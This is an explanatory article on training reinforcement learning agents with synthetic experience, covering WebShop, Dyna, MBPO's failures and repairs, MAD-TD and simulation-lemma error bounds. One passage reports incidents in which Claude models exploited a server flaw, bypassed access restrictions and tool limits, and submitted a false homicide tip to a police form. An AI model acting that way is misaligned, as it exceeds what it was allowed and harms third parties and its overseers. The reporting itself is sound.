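# Training reinforcement learning agents on synthetic experience

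## What synthetic experience is and why agents are trained on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a video game, a robot's workspace, a website), receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Learning this way often takes millions of actions. Synthetic experience is experience generated by a model, usually a neural network, that predicts how the environment would have responded to an action. The agent learns from the prediction as though it had really happened.

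Here, a world model is a learned model that predicts what the environment will do next, given the history and an action. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality, and neural network researchers took up the idea of a "world model" in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds such models.

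### The loop, on a shopping website

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trains agents to shop in a simulated online store stocked with 1.18 million real products scraped from Amazon. For example, a customer might want black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars, and the agent has to find a pair and buy it.

The state is the situation the agent is in at a given moment. In WebShop, the state is a web page, which can be a search page, a page of results, a page for one item, or a page with further details about that item. Strictly, a state is a complete description of the world, and an agent only ever gets a partial view of it, called an observation. In WebShop, for example, every product has hidden attributes, such as "waterproof" or "soft sole", that help determine the agent's reward but that the agent never sees. Much of the literature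 uses "state" loosely for whatever the agent can see.

An action is what the agent does next. On the search page it types a query, and everywhere else it clicks a button. The transition function then gives a probability for each possible next state. WebShop's transitions are deterministic, so the same click on the same page always leads to the same result. On a real shopping site it may not, because stock runs out and search rankings change.

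The agent receives a reward only at the end, when it clicks "Buy". The environment counts how many of the requested attributes and options the product has, adds one if the price is within the limit, and divides by the number of requirements. The sneaker request has four requirements: waterproof, soft sole, colour and price. An agent that buys a waterproof, soft-soled pair within the price limit but in the wrong colour gets 3/4. The environment multiplies this by a score for how well the product type matches the request, because different types of product can meet the same requirements. For example, butter and plant-based meat can both be "cruelty-free" and come in a pack of two.

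One turn of this loop (state, action, reward, next state) is a transition, and a sequence of them from running a policy is a rollout. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over a rollout with later rewards discounted. If γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, and the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The choice of γ can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose a hasty agent buys the red pair with its fourth action, for a reward of 0.75, while a careful agent compares several products and buys a perfect match with its tenth, for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the hasty agent's return is 0.9³ × 0.75, or about 0.55, and the careful agent's is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so training would favour the hasty agent. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about 0.73 and 0.91, so training would favour the careful agent.

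### How a policy learns from experience

The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. In modern work it is a neural network that takes in a state and gives a probability for each action; for an agent on a website it is usually a language model. Training changes the network's weights, θ. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, set out the standard way of doing so, the policy gradient:

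∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · Â(s, a) ]

Here J is the expected return, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better that action is than the alternatives. The update makes an action more probable if it did better than expected and less probable if it did worse.

Methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function V, to estimate the return from each state. It then compares the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, r + γV(s′), with V(s). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), common for language models, has no value function. It runs the policy several times on the same task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Four attempts at the sneakers task that earn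 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the better two get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1.

The average E in the formula is over actions taken by the current policy. Methods that need this are called on-policy. Each update changes the policy, so the old rollouts no longer match it and the algorithm has to collect new ones. On-policy learning therefore needs a great deal of interaction with the environment.

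Off-policy methods can learn from experience collected by any policy. A typical one estimates Q(s, a), the return expected after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. This update doesn't depend on who chose a, or when. For example, a click that led from a results page to a sneaker's page last week still shows how the shop works. Off-policy agents therefore keep past transitions in a replay buffer and draw their training batches from it, using each transition many times. Offline reinforcement learning is the extreme case, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset with no new real interaction.

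### What a model can generate

The smallest unit of synthetic experience is a single transition, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For example, given a results page and a click on the third sneaker, a model predicts the item page and a reward of zero. Some generators produce all four parts. Off-policy methods can easily use synthetic transitions because a developer can put them in the replay buffer with the real ones.

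A model can also generate a whole rollout, such as a complete shopping trip from the first query to the purchase. This gives the agent longer stretches of behaviour to learn from, but each predicted page is an input to the next prediction, so mistakes build on earlier ones (compounding error).

The most ambitious option is a stand-in environment, a model that responds to any action the agent takes, for any number of steps. Because the model responds in place of the website, the learning algorithm needs no modification. On-policy methods also work, because the current policy chooses every action. However, the model must respond sensibly to behaviour that nobody recorded, such as searching for a misspelt brand and then going back three pages. Training will also push the policy towards any situation where the model's responses are wrong in the policy's favour (model exploitation).

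An agent can also use a model of the environment for planning, which means comparing the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Planning improves a decision without changing the policy, whereas synthetic experience is used to train the policy.

### Learned models and hand-written simulators

Programmers wrote the rules by which one WebShop page leads to another, and a conventional search engine ranks the products. Similarly, in physics simulators for robots, engineers write down the equations of motion and the computer solves them. A learned model gets its rules from data. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the narrow usage of "world model" in model-based reinforcement learning as a learned transition function, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward predictor. Other researchers use the term for almost any general-purpose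 simulator, including video generators.

A mistake in a hand-written simulator affects every situation the faulty rule covers, but an engineer can find the line of code and fix it. A learned simulator tends to fail in situations that were rare in its training data, and nobody can identify those situations by inspecting its weights. However, it can be trained on recordings alone, without anyone having to know how a commercial search engine ranks sneakers or write equations for a wet towel.

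Visual realism is also a poor guide to physical accuracy. World Labs distinguishes renderers, which produce images for people to look at, from simulators, which produce a physically faithful state that a program can compute on. It warns that a city that looks flawless from a virtual drone may fail when someone tries to drive through it. An agent in training is like the driver because it has to act in the environment.

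Either kind of simulator leaves a sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance when a policy moves from the simulation to the real environment. The gap can be small. Yao and colleagues tested their WebShop agents on amazon.com and ebay.com, and the agents performed about as well as in the simulated store, despite the different products and search engines. Reducing every page to a simple text format helped, because it hides many of the differences between shops.

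### Why not just use the real environment?

Some of the reasons are practical. Suppose that an agent tries each of WebShop's 12,087 shopping instructions ten times on a live site, that each attempt takes six pages, and that each page takes two seconds to load. The agent would load about 725,000 pages and spend nearly 17 days waiting. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the wait, if the site's owner allowed it. More complex software takes more computing resources to run. Chen and colleagues point out that existing environments often need a virtual machine or a similar container for each copy, which makes large batches of rollouts expensive.

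A more awkward problem is that a live online shop can't be reset. Reinforcement learning normally returns the environment to its starting point after every attempt, and GRPO depends on this because it compares several attempts at the same task. But the first order changes the shop's stock, the order history and perhaps the recommendations. Rewards can also be unreliable, because a correct action may be marked as a failure if the page has changed between visits.

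Some actions also cannot be undone. Each completed attempt in the example above places an order, for a total of more than 120,000 orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent deleting an item on a real website. For robots and self-driving cars, the equivalent is a collision, and simulation lets them practice in situations too dangerous to stage.

These side effects have occurred on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, bypassed restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool.

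On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote in the site's tip form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and found it in their records marked as spam and never forwarded.

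Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases minimal. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nonetheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny adds that the suspension lasts until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

These incidents happened in evaluations and internal use, so they are only indirect evidence about training. If anything, reinforcement learning would increase the risk, because the agent repeats each task many times and exploration leads it to try unlikely actions. A list of forbidden actions covers only those its writer thought of. If a model had simulated the police site, the false tip would not have reached the police.

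### Three things to count

The usual measure of success in this field is sample efficiency, meaning how well an agent performs for a given number of real interactions. A method that reaches the same return with a tenth of the real steps is ten times as sample-efficient. The measure involves three separate quantities: the real steps the agent takes while its policy trains, the real data used to build the generator, and the computation.

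In an invented example of how the second can disappear, one team trains its shopping agent directly on a live site. Another records 20,000 shopping trips of eight steps each, trains a generator on them, and lets its agent practise on pages the generator writes, at 500 tokens (word fragments) a page. Both agents end up equally good.

| | Direct training | Training on generated pages |
|---|---|---|
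| Real steps while the policy trains | 100,000 | 0 |
| Real steps used to build the generator | 0 | 160,000 |
| Generated steps | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Tokens written by the generator | 0 | 1 billion |

The second team can truthfully report "zero real interactions" during policy training, even though it used 60 per cent more real data than the first team, plus a billion tokens of computation.

Its method may still be a good one. If the recordings already existed, for example as logs of human customers, they added no expense, and no agent made mistakes on a live site to produce them. If the same generator trains ten different agents, the real data come to 16,000 steps for each, far below the first team's 100,000. Whether the method saves anything depends on which quantity is scarce, and readers can judge that only if the paper reports all of them.

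Agents trained only on synthetic interactions can still depend on real data. Chen and colleagues report that DreamGym matched standard training when its agents used only synthetic interactions, but they had first trained the simulator on recorded trajectories from real environments. Hand-written simulators also draw on real data and human work. WebShop's agents took no steps on Amazon during training, but its builders scraped 1,181,436 products, paid crowd workers to write the instructions, and collected more than 1,600 human demonstrations.

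Two sources of real experience are especially easy to leave out of the count. When a language model generates the synthetic experience, its original training on web text probably included many descriptions of shops, and nobody can say how many real interactions those are worth. The other source is test runs. If a team tries twenty versions of its policy on the live site and keeps the best one, it has used those runs to choose the policy, so they should be counted with the real training steps.

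## Short rollouts from a learned dynamics model

An agent can benefit greatly from a model that predicts only one step ahead. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, proposed Dyna, in which the agent learns a model of its environment while it acts and trains on both the model's predictions and real experience. Researchers still call such methods "Dyna-style".

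### Dyna

The simplest version builds on Q-learning, the off-policy update towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′) from the previous section. Dyna repeats four steps:

1. The agent takes an action in the real environment and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It updates Q for the state and action it has just tried.
3. It updates its model. In a small environment the model can be a table listing the reward and next state that followed each action in each state.
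4. It picks k entries from the model at random and updates Q for each of them, as though it had just taken that action again.

A corridor has four squares, A, B, C and D, and a goal beyond D. The move from D into the goal earns 1 and every other move earns 0. The discount γ is 0.9, all values start at 0, and each update replaces the old value entirely, which is safe because the corridor always behaves the same way. On the first trip, the agent computes 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 for each of the first three moves, because the values ahead are still 0. Only the value of the last move changes, to 1. On the second trip, the value of moving right from C becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and each further trip carries the value back one more square.

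| Method and real moves so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 4 moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q-learning, 8 moves | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Q-learning, 12 moves | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Q-learning, 16 moves | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Dyna, 4 moves and enough extra updates | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After one trip, Dyna's model holds all four moves. Extra updates of C, B and A, in that order, then carry the goal's value back to A without another real move. Because Dyna draws stored moves at random, it needs four draws on average to pick C, four more for B and four more for A, or about 12 updates in all. These updates only spread what the agent has learned from real moves, so they copy zeros until it has reached the goal once.

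Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* reports the same pattern in a 6-by-9 maze. Without extra updates, the agent learned one more step on each trip. With 100 extra updates per real step, it usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give figures for a larger maze with 3,277 states:

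| Needed to converge | Q-learning | Dyna | Prioritized sweeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real steps | 531,000 | 62,000 | 28,000 |
| Value updates | 531,000 | 3,055,000 | 1,010,000 |

Dyna needed less than an eighth of the real steps but about six times the computation. Prioritized sweeping improves on it by choosing which updates to make. When the value of a state changes sharply, the states that lead to it move to the front of the queue, so in the corridor the agent would update C, then B, then A.

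Sutton also tested Dyna in mazes that changed, which left the agent's model out of date. In one test, the short route closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. Dyna agents using Q-learning walked into the new barrier, corrected their models and found the other route after about 800 more steps. In another test, a shortcut opened while the old route stayed available, and the ordinary Dyna agent never found it because it had no reason to revisit a spot where its model showed a wall. An agent soon discovers that its model is too optimistic when it doesn't receive the reward it expected, but an overly pessimistic model can go uncorrected indefinitely. Sutton addressed this by adding a bonus for actions that the agent had not tried for a long time.

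### Model-Based Policy Optimization

A table works for a maze, but a walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so the robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice. A neural network can predict what happens in states close to those in its training data, but its predictions contain errors, and the errors compound in a long rollout.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, dealt with this by keeping the rollouts short. They tested their method, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), on simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo. In this line of research, MuJoCo serves as the real environment, so a "real" step is a step in MuJoCo, and a synthetic step comes from a neural network trained to imitate MuJoCo.

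MBPO adds a learned dynamics model to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that trains a policy, called the actor, and a network that estimates Q, called the critic. SAC also rewards the actor for varying its actions, which makes it explore.

MBPO's model is an ensemble of seven networks. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every component of the next state and for the reward. The variance represents noise in the outcome. Each network trains on a different random resample of the real data, so the networks tend to disagree where data are scarce. To generate a transition, MBPO picks one of the seven at random, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any single network.

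For every real step, MBPO draws 400 states from the replay buffer. It runs the current policy in the model for k steps from each state and stores the results in a separate buffer. Since every rollout starts from a state the agent visited in the real environment, a 1,000-step task does not require a 1,000-step prediction. With k = 1, the agent gets 400 synthetic transitions for each real one. MBPO then updates its networks 20 to 40 times per real step, where SAC usually updates once, and in the standard settings synthetic transitions make up 95 per cent of each training batch.

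### Why the theory was too pessimistic

Janner and colleagues began with a guarantee. If a policy's return in the model improves by more than some penalty, its return in the real environment must improve too. (The argument is a relative of the simulation lemma, a standard result linking a model's errors to lost return.) For rollouts of length k branched from real states, the penalty is

2r_max × [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ) ]

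Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the model's error on data collected by an older policy, and ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from that older one. The first two terms shrink as k grows, because longer rollouts replace more of the old policy's behaviour with the current policy's, while the last term grows because every step in the model adds error.

Taken literally, the formula implies that a model should never be used. Going from k = 0 to k = 1 reduces the first two terms by a total of ε_π/(1−γ) but increases the last by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ), which is always larger, even for a model that makes no errors on its training data.

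The 2ε_π in the last term causes this problem. It comes from the worst-case assumption that a model's accuracy on the old policy's data carries over hardly at all to a new policy. Janner and colleagues tested this by training a model on data from one policy, then improving the policy without retraining the model and measuring the model's error on the behaviour of each later version. The error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but it rose more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

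This justified replacing ε_m + 2ε_π with an estimate of the model's actual error under the current policy, ε_m′. The first step in the model then reduces the penalty whenever ε_m′ is smaller than ε_π, and after k steps, another one helps as long as γᵏε_π exceeds ε_m′. With γ = 0.99, the best rollout length is 11 steps when the model error is 90 per cent of the policy shift, and 69 steps when it is 50 per cent.

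The formula supports short rollouts but doesn't reliably predict the best length. Janner and colleagues set the rollout length k separately for different tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule raised k from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping k at 1 throughout preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained a worse policy than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful.

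MBPO's results were strong for 2019. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned Hopper from the equivalent of 14 minutes of movement and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, from 40 minutes. Giving SAC as many updates per real step as MBPO, but no model, sped it up only slightly. Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation on Hopper and found that a policy's return in the model closely tracked its return in MuJoCo. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate returns, which seemed harmless at the time.

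### Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite

The tasks in that evaluation came from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement learning environments. The DeepMind Control Suite is another, with similar robots and the same physics engine. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) ran MBPO on both with identical settings. MBPO beat SAC on six Gym tasks. It never improved on an untrained policy in six of fifteen DeepMind Control tasks, though SAC learned those six. On the other nine, it either matched SAC or learned more slowly.

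Without synthetic data, MBPO is SAC, so the synthetic data must have caused the failure. Compounding error could not be the cause, because the experiments used one-step rollouts, which had performed as well as the original longer ones on Gym. Aligned Latent Models (ALM), a Dyna-style method that predicts in a compressed representation of the state, also beat its base algorithm on Gym and failed on the same six DeepMind Control tasks, but it learned those tasks when its synthetic rollouts were removed.

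Long computing times help explain why this went unnoticed for several years. By late 2024 researchers had cited MBPO about 1,000 times, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil knew of only two studies that had tried it on the DeepMind suite. They estimate that running the six failing tasks with the original code, six times each, would have taken more than 100 days on one graphics processor. Their rewritten version took about four days.

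They first suspected that the model was inaccurate. They measured the error in the predicted next state and reward as a percentage of the size of the true values. On all six Gym tasks the error settled well below 25 per cent. On the failing DeepMind tasks it settled above 25 per cent, and on the hopper tasks above 100 per cent, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero. These errors are on the model's own training data, so they don't show how accurate it is in unfamiliar situations. The measure also pools the next state and the reward into one number, so it can hide a large error in a reward between 0 and 1 when there are dozens of larger state variables.

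Next they varied the share of synthetic data in each batch on hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, where a robot has to stand up and stay balanced. The share ranged from zero, which is plain SAC, to MBPO's usual 95 per cent. Returns fell as the share rose, and on humanoid-stand even a very small share reduced them severely.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tuned the model's size, learning rate, retraining frequency and number of rollouts across 441 training runs on the two tasks, but no combination worked consistently. The best single run on hopper-stand briefly reached a return of 93 and then collapsed, whereas SAC averages 300 after the same number of real steps.

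They also replaced the neural networks with a perfect model, the simulator itself, which they altered so that it could start from any state in the replay buffer. MBPO then improved on tasks where it had learned nothing before, but it still did not consistently beat SAC on four of the six tasks tested, and it remained behind on the hopper tasks. So model error caused much of MBPO's poor performance, but not all of it.

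MBPO's critic also estimated returns badly. Rewards in the DeepMind suite lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount of 0.99, returns must lie between 0 and 100. The critic's estimates were around minus 100 million on some tasks and close to 0 on others. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, made the estimates less extreme but did not make MBPO competitive.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested whether the networks had lost their ability to learn, a known effect of making many updates on little data. Resetting the model's weights every 20,000 steps changed nothing. Resetting the actor and critic let MBPO learn three of the six tasks, and on the two with a four-legged robot it overtook ordinary SAC. But SAC with the same resets did much better than MBPO on most tasks.

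Several differences between the two collections might matter. Gym usually ends an attempt when the robot falls over, while the DeepMind suite lets the attempt continue. Gym's rewards have no fixed scale, its humanoid has stiffer joints, and its simulations use smaller time steps and a more accurate numerical method. None of these differences accounts for the whole pattern. For example, MBPO does reasonably well on the DeepMind walker tasks even though attempts there never end early. The difficulty is also not common to all learned models, since DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely inside a world model, performs very well on the DeepMind suite.

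### Two faults in the model's targets

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced most of the collapse to two choices in how MBPO trains its model. To study the model apart from the failing agent, they trained SAC on humanoid-stand and Gym's Walker2d and saved its replay buffers. They then fed the saved transitions to MBPO's ensemble gradually, as if an agent were collecting them.

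On humanoid-stand, the real rewards were well above zero, but the ensemble's predictions clustered near zero. Each network predicts the state and the reward together, and MBPO rescales the network's inputs to a common range but not its targets. If a state variable is typically around 10 and the reward around 0.5, a 10 per cent error in the state variable adds 1 to a summed squared-error loss, while predicting zero reward adds only 0.25. Training therefore mainly reduces the error in the state predictions.

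Because 95 per cent of each batch is synthetic, the critic learns that almost nothing earns a reward. The actor then gets little guidance, explores poorly and collects poor real data, so the model doesn't improve. The agent that never finds the shortcut in Sutton's maze is stuck in the same way. Rescaling each predicted quantity separately brought the reward error close to zero, and MBPO began to learn the task, although it still performed worse than SAC.

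The other fault was that MBPO's networks predict the change from one state to the next, which is common practice because most variables change little in a single step. On humanoid-stand the networks' predicted variance was far higher than on Walker2d, a sign that they were fitting the task badly. Predicting the next state directly sharply reduced this variance. It is less clear why the change is harder to predict on this task. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point to earlier work in which predicted changes amplified small errors in unstable systems.

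They then tested the two fixes on seven failing tasks (one more than the original paper had counted). Rescaling alone brought modest gains, and direct prediction alone brought almost none. With both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks (all three humanoid tasks and both four-legged ones) and kept its advantage on Gym. The share of synthetic data was still 95 per cent.

The repair also helped methods that filter synthetic data. M2AC keeps the half of the synthetic transitions on which the ensemble's predictions agree most and lowers their rewards in proportion to the remaining disagreement. MACURA discards any transition whose uncertainty is above a threshold. On humanoid-stand, the only task on which Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried them, both failed with MBPO's original model and succeeded with the repaired one. This makes sense because seven networks trained with the same flawed target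 can all predict the same wrong reward, and lowering rewards can't help when they are already too low.

The failure is now mostly explained, at least for MBPO, though the repaired version still fails on the two hopper tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil blame the ground-contact sensor, whose signal jumps and so does not fit the smooth bell curve the networks predict. Removing the sensor let the repaired MBPO match SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop. A better model alone is unlikely to close that gap, because in the earlier paper MBPO trailed SAC on hopper even with a perfect model.

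ALM's collapse remains unexplained. No one has tried the repair on it, and ALM predicts rewards with a separate network, so competition between state and reward prediction inside one network cannot be the cause. The repair's practical gain is also uncertain. The repaired MBPO beat ordinary SAC, but the follow-up does not compare it with SAC with periodic resets, which the earlier paper had shown to be much stronger on these tasks.

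### How much synthetic data to use

Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, asked instead why off-policy agents become unstable when they make many updates per real step. They trace the instability to the update target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would take in the next state s′. If an older policy visited s′ and took a different action, the replay buffer has no transition showing what a′ leads to, so training keeps relying on an estimate of its value that is never checked against real data.

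They measured the effect on a simulated dog learning to walk. They held back 5 per cent of the agent's transitions, reset the simulator to those states, and took the action the current policy would choose. The critic's error was clearly larger on these actions than on the held-back data. The critic also overestimated values more as the number of updates per real step rose from 1 to 8 to 16.

Model-Augmented Data for Temporal Difference learning (MAD-TD) replaces 5 per cent of each training batch with one-step predictions from a learned model. Each prediction starts from a real state in the batch and uses the current policy's action, a combination the buffer lacks. The synthetic data closed the gap in the critic's error and removed the early overestimation. On the dog tasks, more updates per real step had left returns flat or lowered them, but with the synthetic data returns held steady or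 rose.

The choice of action mattered. When the model predicted the results of random actions instead, returns fell to roughly the level of training with no synthetic data. SynthER, which enlarges the replay buffer with transitions from a diffusion model, also failed on most of these tasks when Voelcker and colleagues reran it. The critic needed information about particular actions, which other kinds of extra data did not supply.

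In the MAD-TD experiments, raising the share of synthetic data above 5 per cent brought no statistically significant improvement, and very large shares lowered returns, which Voelcker and colleagues interpret as the agent exploiting the model. This seems to conflict with the results of the repaired MBPO, which beats SAC on humanoid tasks with 95 per cent synthetic data. The two methods differ in their models, base algorithms and number of updates, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the same 95 per cent share ruined MBPO's performance on humanoid-stand before the repair and improved it afterwards, so no share is safe for every model. A 5 per cent share limits the damage a bad model can do, and the MAD-TD experiments suggest that it also provides most of the benefit of a good one.

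MAD-TD's model happens to avoid both of MBPO's faults. It predicts the next state directly, in a compressed form whose values have a fixed range, and its training loss treats the reward separately. Accuracy still mattered, since shrinking the model's networks steadily lowered returns, but even a small model with 64 units per layer was better than no model.

On the hardest DeepMind tasks, the humanoid and the dog, MAD-TD matched or beat two strong competitors: TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, and BRO, which uses no model. BRO relies on periodically resetting its networks, which would make a physical robot go back to random movements after each reset. MAD-TD gained almost nothing from resets. But it did worse than BRO on some simple tasks, and it learned slowly where rewards were rare, because better value estimates help little until the agent has found some reward. Its predictions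 also start only from states that earlier policies reached, so it cannot correct the critic in places the agent has never been.

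## How prediction errors turn into lost return

MBPO uses short rollouts to limit compounding error. The amount of return lost to this error depends on the size of the model's mistakes, the length of the rollout and how strongly the environment amplifies small differences.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a model of the online shop predicts the next page correctly 95 per cent of the time, and each prediction is right or wrong independently of the others. The probability of 20 correct pages in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

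| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins everything after it. Some mistakes are harmless, such as a wrong number of customer reviews on a sneaker's page, but others persist. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a false fact in the state of a text-based world model. The model kept carrying the false fact forward when it took its own predictions as inputs. The effect faded in a version that reasoned to a later state without reusing its predicted states.

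No prediction of a quantity such as a joint angle is exactly right, so it matters how fast the error grows. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If a model adds at most 1 millimetre of new error at each step, the total error after 20 steps can reach 20 millimetres when L is 1 and 57 millimetres when L is 1.1, but it stays below 9 millimetres when L is 0.9. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the growth for L above 1 as roughly εL^H/(L − 1), where ε is the one-step error and H is the number of steps.

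Low one-step error therefore doesn't guarantee a good long rollout. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested three trained versions of LeWorldModel, a small world model, on steering a dot through a door between two rooms. The versions' one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. When the goal was 25 frames ahead, the more accurate versions reached it more often. When the goal was 100 frames ahead and the agent had 150 steps to get there, the least accurate version reached 80 per cent of goals, and the other two reached 26 and 14 per cent. The test used one very simple task and a single training seed, and the agent planned with the model instead of training in it, so the result shows only that ranking models by one-step error can fail to predict which will succeed most often.

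*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies for compounding error, including periodically returning to real observations, and concludes that none eliminates it.

### The simulation lemma

Errors in a model matter only if they change the agent's return. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the standard result, the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. By this lemma, if a model's rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to the real ones, every policy earns nearly the same return in the model as in the real environment.

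In symbols, let M be the real environment, with N states, and M̂ the model. Kearns and Singh call M̂ an α-approximation of M if each state's average reward and each transition probability in M̂ is within α of its true value. Write V_M(i) for the return of a policy π that starts in state i. If α is of order (ε/(N·T·G_max))², then for every policy and every starting state

|V_M(i) − V_M̂(i)| ≤ ε

T is the number of steps after which discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. It must be at least (1/(1−γ)) × log(R_max/(ε(1−γ))), where R_max is the largest average reward. G_max is the largest possible return over those T steps, which Kearns and Singh bound by T × R_max.

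The guarantee must cover every policy because the agent uses the model to choose its policy, and nobody knows in advance which one it will choose. But the guarantee requires extreme accuracy. With 100 states, rewards up to 1, a discount of 0.9 and a tolerance ε of 0.1, T is 46, and every probability would have to be right to within about 2 parts in 10 trillion. Kearns and Singh wanted only to show that the data an agent needs grows polynomially, not exponentially, with quantities such as N and T.

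Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the form that researchers now generally use, for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

V is the policy's return in the real environment, and V̂ is its return in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward, and ε_T is the largest total difference between the real and predicted probabilities of the next state. For example, if a click always leads to one page, and the model gives that page a probability of 0.95 and all other pages a combined 0.05, the total difference is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

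The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The formula multiplies reward error by the horizon but transition error by its square, because a wrong state can make the reward wrong at every later step. For this reason, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats reward error as the less severe of the two.

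At long horizons, the bound can exceed the largest return that the environment allows. Lobel and Parr trace this to a step in the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh ε_T of probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They tracked the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead. At least a fraction (1 − ε_T/2) of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t of it is left. For the shop model that is 0.95^t, the same calculation as in the 20-page example. The new bound is

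|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1−ε_T/2))

For a model with perfect rewards and an ε_T of 0.1, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Discount γ | Largest possible return | Usual bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83 |

In their bound, transition error acts like extra discounting. With γ at 0.99, a 5 per cent chance of a transition error at each step lowers the effective discount to 0.94 and shortens the horizon from 100 steps to about 17.

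Lobel and Parr also showed that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, because one simple environment attains it exactly. In that environment, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly predicts a 5 per cent chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that better guarantees require changing what the model learns to predict well, since sharper proofs cannot supply them.

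An agent that finds the best policy in the model can earn a return in the real environment that is lower than the best possible by up to twice the bound. This is because the model may underestimate the return of the truly best policy by the full bound and overestimate the return of the policy the agent picks by the same amount (model exploitation). In the table's middle row, the loss is up to 6.2 out of 10.

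### Errors measured as distances

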